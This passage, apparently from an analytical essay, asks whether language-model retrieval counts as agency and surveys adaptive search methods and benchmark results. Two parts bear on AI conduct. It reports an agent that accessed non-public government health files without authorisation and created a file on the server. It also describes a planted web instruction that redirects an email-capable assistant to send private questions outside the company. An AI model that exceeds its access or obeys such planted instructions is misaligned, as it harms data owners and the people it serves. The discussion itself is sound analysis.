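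Kirsh and Maglio's evidence came from Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill complete rows. The game suited the question because it puts players under time pressure, and every move takes a shape either closer to its final position or further from it. They built a program that played as a standard theory of the time would predict, choosing a position for each shape and then making only the moves required to get there. People played differently, for example by rotating shapes more often than the final position required. Kirsh and Maglio argued that the extra turns helped players recognise a shape and find a place for it.

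In one routine, a player moved a shape to the nearest wall and back before dropping it. This didn't improve the shape's position, but Kirsh and Maglio think it let the player count squares from the wall and check the column. Players used the routine more when a shape had further to fall, which made a misjudgement more likely. Intermediate players normally dropped shapes from an average of about 13 squares up, compared with 19 after moving to the wall. For experts, the averages were about 16 and 20.

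The extra moves don't appear to be mistakes. Mistakes should become rarer with practice, but Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that players undid a larger share of their moves as they improved, even though they also played faster.

Kirsh and Maglio proposed that a theory of planning should represent each situation as a pair, the state of the world *w* and the state of the agent's information *i*. A lookup and an email then change different halves of the pair:

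$$\text{lookup: } (w, i) \to (w, i') \qquad\qquad \text{email: } (w, i) \to (w', i)$$

This is a simplification, since a sender also learns that the email has gone, but it shows why a planner must count information as a benefit, as well as changes to *w*. A search takes time and money and leaves *w* as it was, so a planner that valued only changes to the world would never search. Kirsh and Maglio compare the trade-off to shopping for a camera, where it makes sense to visit another shop only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of the trip.

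Retrieval fits the category of epistemic actions well. Kirsh and Maglio describe these as ways "to change the input to an agent's information-processing system", and retrieval changes a model's input by adding a passage to it. Retrieval can still count as the model's action when a harness carries it out, just as rotating a shape in Tetris counts as the player's action even though the player only presses a key and the game's software rotates the shape.

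The fit is imperfect, however, because Kirsh and Maglio distinguished ordinary actions that people use to learn something from movements of a sensor, such as a shift of gaze. A critic could say that a database search is more like a shift of gaze than a move in Tetris, because the player alters the screen. This is a fair point about the category, but it gives little reason to reject the premise. Directing a sensor involves a choice even if it moves nothing else, and Kirsh and Maglio report that robotics researchers had already begun to treat it as something an agent chooses to do, alongside its other actions.

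The two categories also overlap when the goal is a piece of information. Someone who asks for Ana's start date wants only the date, so the search is most of the work. For the question about parental leave, the same search is a step that makes a later query possible.

Recognising an epistemic action is a harder problem. Neth and Payne (2002) point out in *Thinking by Doing* that only its cognitive motives and consequences distinguish it, and neither is directly observable. A log of search calls therefore cannot show that a model searched to fill a gap in its knowledge. Kirsh and Maglio inferred the purpose of the trip to the wall from its pattern, since players made it more often when they had more reason to check. Comparable evidence about a model would be that it searches more when its unaided answer is likely to be wrong. Such evidence bears on the third premise, and the first can be true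 without it.

### Lookups with side effects

The lookup discussed so far is harmless and internal. Other lookups have effects beyond informing the model, even when the tool has no permission to write or delete anything.

A query can disclose private information. Suppose the assistant reads in Ana's file that she has a rare illness and searches the public web for "parental leave extension" together with her name and the name of the illness. The company that runs the search engine now has that information, even if the search returns no results. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists leaking private information among the immediate harms that autonomous AI can cause. The search has an epistemic purpose, but it also has an effect outside the system that nobody can easily reverse. The same leak can happen without any choice by the model, for example if a person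 types Ana's name and illness into a Case B system whose code forwards every question to an outside search service.

A retrieved page can change what the model does next. Suppose somebody edits a page in the policy archive to instruct AI assistants to forward all questions about leave to an outside address. The harness puts this instruction in the model's input with the rest of the page, and the model may follow it. A model that can only search and answer will probably give a strange answer, but one that can send email may send private questions outside the company.

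The planted instruction supports the premise less than the leak does. The harmful act is the email, and the search is only how the instruction reached the model. Similarly, when a driver turns the wrong way because of a false road sign, the turn is the action and reading the sign is a cause of it. Every useful lookup also redirects later behaviour to some extent, as Ana's hire date does when it shapes the next query. The planted instruction differs in that an outsider chose the direction.

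Reading can also be the harm itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government considered the breach serious even though the portal held only aggregated data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, but the agent did create a small test file on the server, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, so it did more than read. The official complaint nevertheless concerned the access, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for entering websites in ways its models "were not authorised to". A burglar who photographs a letter and leaves it on the desk has not altered the letter, but has changed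 who has the information. The case against the premise overlooks changes of that kind.

### How much action the premise needs

It is too strict to require that an action change the world outside the system. By that standard, a search of the company's own records is not an action, because it only leaves log entries and uses some electricity, as a chatbot does when it answers from memory. But a scout who walks the hills all afternoon and finds a campsite has acted by searching, even though the search barely changes the hills.

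At the other extreme, anything a system can do in its environment could count as an action. Feng and colleagues come close to this view when they list fetching information from a website and clicking a button as examples of an agent's actions. They also tie agency to the available tools, so a system with only a calculator, however long it runs unattended, may have less agency than one that can browse the web. Their usage matches how developers speak, but they offer it as a definition and do not argue that fetching should count as an action.

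The premise needs something between the two, an output that affects what the system learns next in a way that bears on its goal. A harmless internal lookup fully meets that standard. The query "Ana start date" brings one record into the model's input instead of another, and that record makes a correct answer possible. In Case C this happens at most once, and the lookup affects nobody until the model uses the result in an answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's score of zero is sensible for the lookup's direct impact, but the lookup is still an epistemic action.

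Ordinary software also meets this standard, so accepting the premise on these terms concedes very little. A payroll program that looks up an employee's tax rate also determines what it reads next, and it needs the rate to calculate the right pay. Retrieval serves the same function in Case B as in Case C, and it may return the same passages. If Case C comes closer to agency than a payroll program does, it must be because of how the model decides to search.

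## How a model decides to search, and how well

The second and third premises are that the model chooses to search and that its choice responds to something it lacks. Whether each is true depends on how the particular system decides to search, and developers have designed that process in very different ways.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Decision*, survey research on how training shapes the way models search for information. They separate recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve, and estimating whether retrieval is worthwhile. The office assistant could do any of these without the others. It might be unsure whether Ana will take leave next year, a question no document can answer. It might search for a fact it could have recalled because the developer has forced the call.

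### When a search is worth making

A search is worth making when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds the cost of the search. Let $p_m$ be the probability that the model answers correctly from memory, meaning from what it learned in training, and let $p_s$ be the probability that it answers correctly after a search. If a right answer is worth $V$ and a search costs $C$ in fees and delay, the model should search when

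$$(p_s - p_m)\,V > C$$

Suppose a model would be right 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with a search. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and searching subtracts 0.10. The model's expected score is 0.80 with a search (0.90 − 0.10) and 0.60 without one, so it should search.

Suppose that memory accuracy is 0.97 and the other figures stay the same. The gain becomes −0.07, so the model should not search even if there is no penalty for searching, because the retrieved text would introduce more errors than it corrected. With the penalty assumed here, even a perfect search engine would not justify searching, since it could add only 0.03, which is less than the penalty.

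With these figures, searching stops being worthwhile once memory accuracy reaches 0.80. That threshold rises with the stakes. If Ana could lose a month of leave because of a mistake, so that a right answer is worth 10, the model should search whenever its memory accuracy is below 0.89.

The rule requires an estimate of $p_s$, which depends on documents the model has not read. Huang and colleagues list this as an open problem, particularly where costs and the quality of sources change. The estimates are easy for Ana's start date, because the model cannot have learned the date in training and the personnel database almost certainly contains it. They are harder for a question about how much parental leave the law guarantees. The model may recall a figure that was correct when its training ended, and nothing in the question indicates that the law has changed since.

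### Where the decision comes from

The decision to search can be made entirely outside the model. A programmer might write a rule that triggers a search whenever a question contains the word "latest", or train a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to sort questions into groups. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, Adaptive-RAG, whose classifier estimates how complex a question is and selects no retrieval, one retrieval or a series of them. The second premise fails here because, as in Case B, the language model only receives whatever text the system retrieves for it.

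FLARE, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, decides when to search based on the probabilities the model gives its own words. The model drafts the next sentence of its answer, and the software checks the probability of each word. If every probability is above a threshold, the software keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it turns the draft into a search query, adds the retrieved passages to the input and has the model write the sentence again. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the model drafts "Ana is entitled to sixteen weeks" with a probability of 0.3 for "sixteen", the software searches for Ana's entitlement.

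In FLARE, the model produces word probabilities and ordinary code compares them with a threshold, so the model chooses to search only in a weak sense. The probabilities are also an imperfect signal of when to search. A word can have a low probability because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence, and a model can give a high probability to a wrong figure.

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in the same year, makes the decision part of the text the model writes. They added special tokens to the model's vocabulary, including one that calls for retrieval. A stronger model labelled where retrieval would help in a set of sample texts, and a second model learned to reproduce those labels and inserted the tokens into much more training text. The main model then learned to predict the tokens along with ordinary words. When it writes the retrieval token, the software fetches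 passages. This is a more elaborate version of LaMDA's choice between the toolset and the user. A developer can still control retrieval from outside the model by setting how probable the token must be before a search runs.

Most commercial assistants use a general tool-calling format instead, with a description of the search tool and perhaps some instructions about when to use it. The decision again comes down to the next token. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, express it as a probability:

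$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p(\text{token that opens a call})}{p(\text{token that opens a call}) + p(\text{most probable other token})}$$

If the token that opens a call has a probability of 0.45 and the next most probable token has 0.30, then $P(\text{call})$ is 0.60. Software that always takes the most probable token will produce a call whenever $P(\text{call})$ is above 0.5. Instructions work by shifting these probabilities. No part of this process calculates $p_s$, $p_m$ or the cost, although training may have led the model to roughly follow the rule.

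### Training a model to search only when it should

Reinforcement learning can instil such habits more directly. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the model isn't penalized for unnecessary searches. Lin and colleagues found that models trained this way, with a method called Search-R1, searched on nearly every question. These models could have answered from memory but almost never did, so from the outside they behaved like Case B.

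The obvious remedy is to charge for searches. For an attempt that made $n$ searches, Lin and colleagues tried the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,n & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer from memory earns 1, and a right answer after two searches earns 0.90. This penalty is small enough that a model following the decision rule would still search whenever a search made a real difference. In practice, the models learned to search too little. Averaged over seven sets of questions, one of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, gave exactly the expected answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 38.1% when it had learned to search on every question.

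AdaSearch, the method Lin and colleagues propose, does not penalize searches. It trains the model to answer questions, and then separately to judge whether it needs to search. In the first stage, the model practises answering both from memory and with search, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then has the model answer each training question from memory several times. If at least half the answers are right, the correct verdict for that question is that the model does not need to search. In the second stage, the model learns to reason briefly about a question and reach the correct verdict. The finished system first prompts the model for this verdict on each question, and code then instructs the model either to answer from memory or to search.

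The Qwen model trained this way gave the expected answer 36.0% of the time. Meta's Llama model did so 39.0% of the time, compared with 40.7% when it always searched. The method cut searches by 34 to 38%, which is worthwhile if searches are expensive, but the models' decisions about when to search were not very reliable. Of the questions each model chose to answer without searching, memory was sufficient for about 45% on average for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Both models were small, with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Lin and colleagues tested nothing larger than seven billion.

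AdaSearch also departs from the decision rule because its training labels depend only on $p_m$. In the worked example, a model that is right 60% of the time from memory would learn to answer without searching, even though a search would raise its accuracy to 90% with modest overhead. Raising the threshold above one half should help in such cases, and Lin and colleagues found that this increased accuracy but also led to more searches. Huang and colleagues' CoBRA method follows the rule more closely because it trains on paired outcomes for the same question, with and without the tool.

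### Whether models search more when they need to

The test, as with the extra moves in Tetris, is whether a model searches more on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Cheng and colleagues ran this test on four small open models with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If a model failed a question even once, they counted it as a question that model needed to search for. They then offered the model a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. A mismatch means that the model searched when it didn't need to, or didn't search when it did.

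| Model | Searched when memory was unreliable | Searched when memory was reliable | Mismatches | Mismatches if it had never searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

All four models searched more often when they had reason to, which gives some support to the third premise. But the differences are small, and a fixed rule of never searching would have produced fewer mismatches than any of the models. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because it treats a wasted search as just as bad as a missing one. By the decision rule, a missing search is worse whenever right answers are valuable and searches use few resources.

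Whether the model called tools too often or too rarely also varied with the task. On a set of 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called a calculator needlessly 1,526 times and failed to call it when necessary only 140 times. On the factual questions, the same model missed necessary calls more often than it made needless ones, so a general tendency to call tools cannot explain both results.

### Tool overuse

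In other tests, models searched more than necessary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built tasks ranging in difficulty from adding 20 and 20 or naming the capital of France to arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented people and events. They ran six open models without instructions on when to use tools. On 750 easy tasks, which the models could mostly solve without tools, the smallest model made 864 tool calls and the largest made 1,482.

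Instructions were a crude way to correct this. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary had almost no effect on the number of calls. When Sun and colleagues gave the same instruction to a Qwen model on 250 ordinary factual questions, its searches rose from 263 to 377. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls, but it did so on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and accuracy fell by an average of about 11 percentage points on hard tasks and 6 on easy ones. Asking for reasoning first helped the Qwen models somewhat but badly hurt the Llama models. One Llama model's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call it was going to make but never wrote a valid one.

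A needless search can also make the answer worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some concern the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out an essential detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The right response to such a question is to decline, point out the problem or ask for clarification.

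Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of suitable responses to unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Under the decision rule, a model should therefore search on answerable questions if searching uses few enough resources, and never on unanswerable ones. The worst results came from questions with missing information. For example, a search for Georgia's capital will find pages about Tbilisi and Atlanta, but no page can establish which one the user meant, so the model gains material for an answer while still having reason not to give one.

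Xie and colleagues measured the cost with a figure they call tokens per correctness. A token is the word or word fragment a model reads or writes. If the model writes $g$ tokens, reads $x$ tokens and makes $s$ searches on each question, the measure is

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

The weights reflect typical prices, so one search counts as much as writing 500 tokens. Average cost per correct response doubled with search, from 382 to 765. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high nearly tripled the cost, but accuracy on answerable questions rose by only half a percentage point, and suitable responses to unanswerable ones fell by 1.2 points.

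These findings count against a simple version of the third premise, in which a model notices a gap and searches to fill it. When a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the missing information is which Georgia they mean, so a model that searches for the answer is trying to fill the wrong gap.

### Questions about later news

The tests so far mostly used open models in a laboratory setup. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, examined commercial models with their vendors' own search tools. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Half concerned details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as outsiders could tell, the models' training had ended before those dates. The other half concerned widely known facts, such as which treaty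 regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer", so a model could abstain.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did well. Each searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. With search, both chose the right option for 83% of the news questions. The models got at least 98.5% of the familiar questions right without search, so they had almost nothing to gain from searching on those.

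Mistral Small behaved quite differently. It gave a usable response to 191 news questions. It searched on 39 of them and got 38 right. It did not search on the other 152, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information". These abstentions look like reports of a gap in its knowledge, yet the model did not use a tool that would probably have filled the gap. Pathirage and Srijomkwan point out that abstention is weak evidence that a model has noticed a gap, because the model may simply have a habit of abstaining. But without any tools, Mistral Small abstained on 43% of the news questions and on almost none of the familiar ones, so the habit was at least selective.

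To combine these outcomes, Pathirage and Srijomkwan use a Net Awareness Score, which they calculate on the news questions:

$$\text{NAS} = \frac{\text{aware responses} - \text{unaware responses}}{\text{number of news questions}}$$

A response is aware if the model searched and answered correctly. It is unaware if the model did not search and either answered incorrectly or answered correctly for a reason that a separate judging model rejected. It is neutral if the model answered correctly without searching, for a reason the judge accepted, or if it searched but did not reach the right answer, since the search engine may be at fault. The score is the share of aware responses minus the share of unaware ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-5 mini scores 0.72. Of 200 questions, it searched and answered correctly on 154, neither searched nor answered correctly on 6, and answered a few correctly without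 searching, for reasons the judge rejected. Mistral Small scores −0.51.

The name "awareness" overstates what the score measures, because a model could do fairly well by searching whenever a question referred explicitly to time. About 58% of the news questions contained a time word, such as a year, "recent" or "November", but only one familiar question did. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 and 0.85 on news questions with a time word, but 0.58 and 0.57 on those without one. The share of questions on which each model searched is a cleaner measure of the decision, because it does not depend on whether the answer was right.

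| Model | Familiar questions | News questions with a time word | News questions without a time word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

Time words clearly matter, and they account for nearly all of Mistral Small's searches. But they cannot explain why GPT-5 mini searched on 82% of the news questions without time words and on 1% of the familiar ones. Other features of the wording might explain this difference. News questions tend to ask for a precise detail about a named company or person, while familiar questions tend to be general, so a model that searched more on precise questions would produce similar figures. A better test would use equally precise questions about facts that were and were not in the training data.

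The study has other weaknesses, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan report themselves. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and each answered every question only once per condition. They also received different instructions. Most were given a sentence discouraging searches except for current or obscure information, but through a programming error GPT-5 mini was not, while Grok 4 Fast received a stray line about invoices. The software meant to record searches by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked every response as a search, and the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku were too unreliable to interpret. Some news questions had wrong answer keys, and others referred to "the article" without naming it. The contrast between 90% and 1% is still unlikely to be an accident, but the comparison between GPT-5 mini and Mistral Small may partly reflect the difference in instructions.

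### Reading the decision before the call

A model's output shows only what it did. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question, just before it writes its first word. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of the activations.

Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools. They report the results as area under the curve, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than one that doesn't. The probes reached 0.89 to 0.96 on the team's own graded tasks, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar but weaker signal in two other models. Its probes correctly predicted whether the next step called for a tool about 75% of the time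 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and about 71% for Google's Gemma.

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that models already know when they need a tool is a generous reading of their results. A sum with trillions in it looks different from 20 + 20, so a probe could detect the long numbers without detecting anything about the model's abilities. On six ordinary sets of factual questions, where hard and easy items look more alike, the probe's score dropped to between 0.64 and 0.84. A probe trained on each model's actual failures did work slightly better than one trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, but Sun and colleagues accept that surface cues may still contribute.

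*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's activations reveal which tool a request calls for, but that a separate text encoder, which processes only the words of the request, identifies the tool about as well. The activations may therefore just reflect what the request is about. This result concerns which tool to call, not whether to call one, so it doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, but the same comparison would be a good way to check their claim.

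Even a real signal of need would not establish the third premise, because the model might not use it. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it was about to call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. If need drove the call, the two directions should line up in the final layers, where the next token is determined. They were instead close to perpendicular there, so moving the activations along one direction barely changes the other probe's prediction. In the two models they examined, Cheng and colleagues traced most mismatches between need and action to cases where the need probe was right and the model acted otherwise. They call this a gap between knowing and doing, and it resembles Mistral Small's abstentions. But their need probe was fairly weak on factual questions, so the evidence for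 the gap is stronger for arithmetic than for search.

### Whether an if-statement could do the same

A critic can accept that some models search when they should and still see nothing that resembles agency. The decision rule compares two numbers. Programmers write such comparisons every day as if-statements, which run a step only if some condition is true, and no one thinks an if-statement makes a program an agent.

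The probe experiments strengthen this objection, because in some of them a fixed threshold decided when to call a tool better than the model did. Sun and colleagues used a threshold on their probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut one Qwen model's calls from 0.94 to 0.58 per task, while its accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe's threshold gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a threshold on the model's own probability of starting a call. The method worked less well elsewhere, and one Llama model lost almost 10 points of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues went further and let their probe force or forbid the call. On factual questions, this reduced mismatches from 30.5% to 19.9% for one model and from 28.7% to 15.9% for another.

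The usual reply is that the model's decision covers cases no one listed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions provide a rough test of this, because a programmer could have used their pattern for finding time words as a search rule. The rule would have triggered on 117 of the 200 news questions, which needed a search, and 1 of the 200 familiar ones, which didn't. GPT-5 mini did better, searching on 183 and 2, even though Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote the pattern after they had the questions. The rule would have done much better than Mistral Small, which searched on about a fifth of the news questions.

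A programmer could add more words to the list, but it would never cover every question. Suppose the personnel officer asks, "Is Ana on the old twelve weeks?" The question doesn't mention leave or a year, and it contains none of the listed words. A capable model can still connect "the old twelve weeks" with a policy that may have changed and search the archive.

The reply also explains why the probes succeed. Their if-statements are short because the model has already done the difficult part by turning an unfamiliar question into numbers from which a simple sum can predict failure. An if-statement could apply the same rule, as a critic says, only if something supplied those numbers. In AdaSearch, too, the model produces the verdict and ordinary code acts on it.

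But trained classifiers also handle cases that nobody listed. Adaptive-RAG's classifier does this with new questions, and a spam filter does it with new messages. Both respond to features of their input in ways that no programmer specified, and few people would call either one an agent for that reason. The reply therefore distinguishes a language model from a handwritten if-statement, but not from a trained classifier.

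In Case C, the two differ mostly in where the decision to search is made. The language model chooses to search if it writes the call itself, but not if the classifier decides. This is a choice at least in the ordinary sense that a program's output selects one path over another. Whether it is the model's own choice is a separate question. Letting the model decide has one practical advantage, since the same model can write the query and judge whether the result answers the question, but it has little opportunity to use this advantage when only one search is allowed.

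## What changes when one result determines the next step

Most of the definitions that count Case D as an agent and Case C as something less rely on what happens after the first result. The same model can run in both cases, but in Case C it has to answer after that result, while in Case D it can search again.

### One function and one policy

Suppose the model does search in Case C. Let $q$ be the question, $u(q)$ the search phrase the model writes, and $R$ the search tool, which returns text for any phrase. The answer is then

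$$y = f\big(q,\; R(u(q))\big)$$

where $f$ stands for the model writing an answer from the question and the retrieved text. The search phrase depends only on the question.

To describe Case D, one needs a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in every situation. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid q, h_t), \qquad h_t = \big((a_1, o_1), \ldots, (a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\big)$$

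Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is its result, and $h_t$ is the history up to that step. The possible actions include every search phrase the model could write and every answer it could give. An answer ends the run, so stopping is one of the actions.

Changing Ana's hire date in the leave question shows the difference. The middle column below uses the date in her file, and the right-hand column uses a hypothetical date of September 2024.

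| Step | Hired 3 March 2023 | Hired 3 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "Ana hire date" | Search "Ana hire date" |
| 2 | Search "parental leave policy issued after March 2023" | Search "parental leave policy issued after September 2024" |
| 3 | Search for the older version, to compare it with the July 2024 one | Answer that the policy has not changed |
| 4 | Answer that leave rose from twelve weeks to sixteen | |

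The model makes the same search at step 1 in both columns because its input is the same. Its searches at step 2 differ even though the question is identical, so the question alone cannot determine the second search. The model cannot write its second query until it has the hire date.

A model could avoid waiting for the date by requesting the full version history or sending one query for each possible hire date, but such plans grow with the number of results the model must allow for. *Think Before You Retrieve* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of systems that split a question into parts in advance, which is that they commit to a plan before seeing any documents and so cannot recover if it leaves out something important.

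Huang and colleagues' formula also covers the single call, which is the same policy with a limit of one search. A developer can therefore turn Case C into Case D by changing the search limit in the harness. The model stays the same, so if only Case D is an agent, its agency must belong to the model and harness together.

The policy also stays the same during a run. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use the feedback "to adapt their action policy." On a strict reading, Case D fails this definition because only the history changes, and the model would respond to the same history with the same probabilities tomorrow. On a looser reading, Case D meets it because the model's behaviour changes as results come in.

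### Repeating, responding and stopping

People use "iteration" to mean repeating a step, responding to results, or choosing when to stop. A system can do any of these without the others.

A script might always run three searches, adding "2022", "2023" or "2024" to the user's question each time. It might find both versions of the leave policy, but no result affects the next query. The script is therefore running Case B three times, which doesn't make it any more of an agent.

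A thermostat responds to results. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and the heating raises the next temperature it reads. However, its designer fixed both actions and the conditions for each, and it has no action that ends the task. Franklin, Graesser and Wooldridge all accepted thermostats as agents. Anyone who disagrees has to accept that feedback is not sufficient for agency.

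In Orion, the search system that Vijay and colleagues built, a small language model writes each query after reading the earlier results, and it can abandon an unproductive line of search. But the model doesn't have to judge whether it has found enough. In the formal description of the task, a run ends when the target document appears among the top results or after five turns.

A system can repeat, respond to results and stop without being much of an agent. A download program can try one server, switch to another if the file arrives damaged, and stop once it has a good copy, but a programmer wrote down each of its few possible responses. A language model can also respond to results that nobody listed in advance, and the loop gives it more chances to do so than Case C, where it can use this flexibility only in writing one query.

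Huang and colleagues argue that search control also requires the model to base its decisions on what it has just observed, and that running several searches is not enough. They propose testing this directly by changing only the latest result, keeping the question, the earlier steps and the remaining search allowance the same, and checking whether the next action changes appropriately. In the leave example, a tester could replace "3 March 2023" with "3 September 2024" or "two employees match this name". The script would carry on as before, while a capable model should change the date in its query or find out which Ana the officer means. The survey lists this sensitivity to feedback among the things the search-control studies it reviewed have not yet established.

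### One search made and one search allowed

If the officer asks only when Ana started work, the systems in Cases C and D both search once, find the date and answer, so their transcripts are identical. But if the database had returned two employees called Ana, only the system in Case D could have searched again. The transcripts don't show this difference because they cover only the result that the database actually returned.

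This difference matters if agency is a capacity, as in the working definition used here, because a system can have a capacity without using it on a given occasion. But permission to search again is not enough. If a model always answers after one result, however useless, a higher search limit gives it no more control than it has in Case C.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside programs sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. It grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, about 48% of which contained a single query. The service did not record which models the programs used, what instructions the models had, or what controlled the searching. A single-query session could therefore have come from a fixed pipeline, a model limited to one query, or a model that was free to continue and chose to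 stop.

Sessions with several queries are a little more informative. Ning and colleagues measured how often the new words in a query had already appeared in the results of earlier searches:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{new query words found in earlier results}}{\text{all new query words}}$$

The average was 54%, which suggests that results often shaped the next query. But the measure can miss a dependence or show one that does not exist. In the leave example, the second query adds six words of substance ("parental", "leave", "policy", "issued", "March" and "2023"), and only the last two come from the first result. The rate is therefore 33%, even though the model could not have written the query without that result. The script that adds years to the question could score higher if its early results happened to contain the years it would have added anyway.

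Ning and colleagues found that about 32% of the follow-up queries in their sample were near-copies of the previous query, and on average these returned 78% of the same documents. In fact-seeking sessions, the share of near-copies rose to about 43% by the ninth step. They cannot tell whether these programs were stuck, checking something or following a fixed rule. Finding out requires reading the harness code, or rerunning the system and giving it a different result.

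### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made the loop a standard research method with *ReAct*. They gave Google's language model PaLM a few worked examples in which a person had written out a thought, an action and its result, and repeated this sequence until the question was answered. The model then followed the same pattern for a new question. It could search for a Wikipedia page and read the first five sentences, look up the next sentence that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

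Yao and colleagues treated thoughts as a further type of action. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outside actions and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, the model chooses from

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

A thought returns no result, but it stays in the history and can influence later steps. For the leave question, the model might write, "Ana started in March 2023, so I need later versions of the policy," and then search for them.

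The accuracy results were mixed. Each question in HotpotQA requires at least two Wikipedia passages, and in FEVER the model judges whether a claim is supported, contradicted or undecided.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from memory, no search | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Search loop without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Search loop with thoughts (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |

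On HotpotQA, the set that seems to need a loop most, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by each method to find out why. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including frequent cases where the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed searches that found nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately weak, which probably held ReAct back.

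Combining the loop with memory produced the best scores. On HotpotQA, the software ran the loop first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, used the most common of 21 answers from memory, which raised accuracy to 35.1%. On FEVER, it started from memory and switched to the loop when no answer got at least half the votes, and accuracy reached 64.6%. The software switched based on a step limit in the first case and a vote count in the second, although Yao and colleagues describe this as letting the model decide when to switch.

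*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, to close similarity between the worked examples and the new task rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as the use of synonyms, also affected the results. If this is right, a model that produces sensible thoughts may be copying a familiar sequence more than responding to what it finds. The critique concerns models that learn the pattern from examples in their input, so it applies less directly to models that developers have trained to search.

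### Training the loop as a whole

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning. The model reasons in text and writes either a search phrase, which the software runs, or an answer. If it writes neither, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The run ends when the model answers or reaches a maximum number of actions. The code sets this limit, while the instructions tell the model that it may search as often as it wants.

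The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so no one labels individual searches as good or bad. If a run finds Ana's hire date, then finds the later policy and answers correctly, training makes that sequence of outputs more likely. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved text from this adjustment, so the model learned only from the words it had written. Without the exclusion, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

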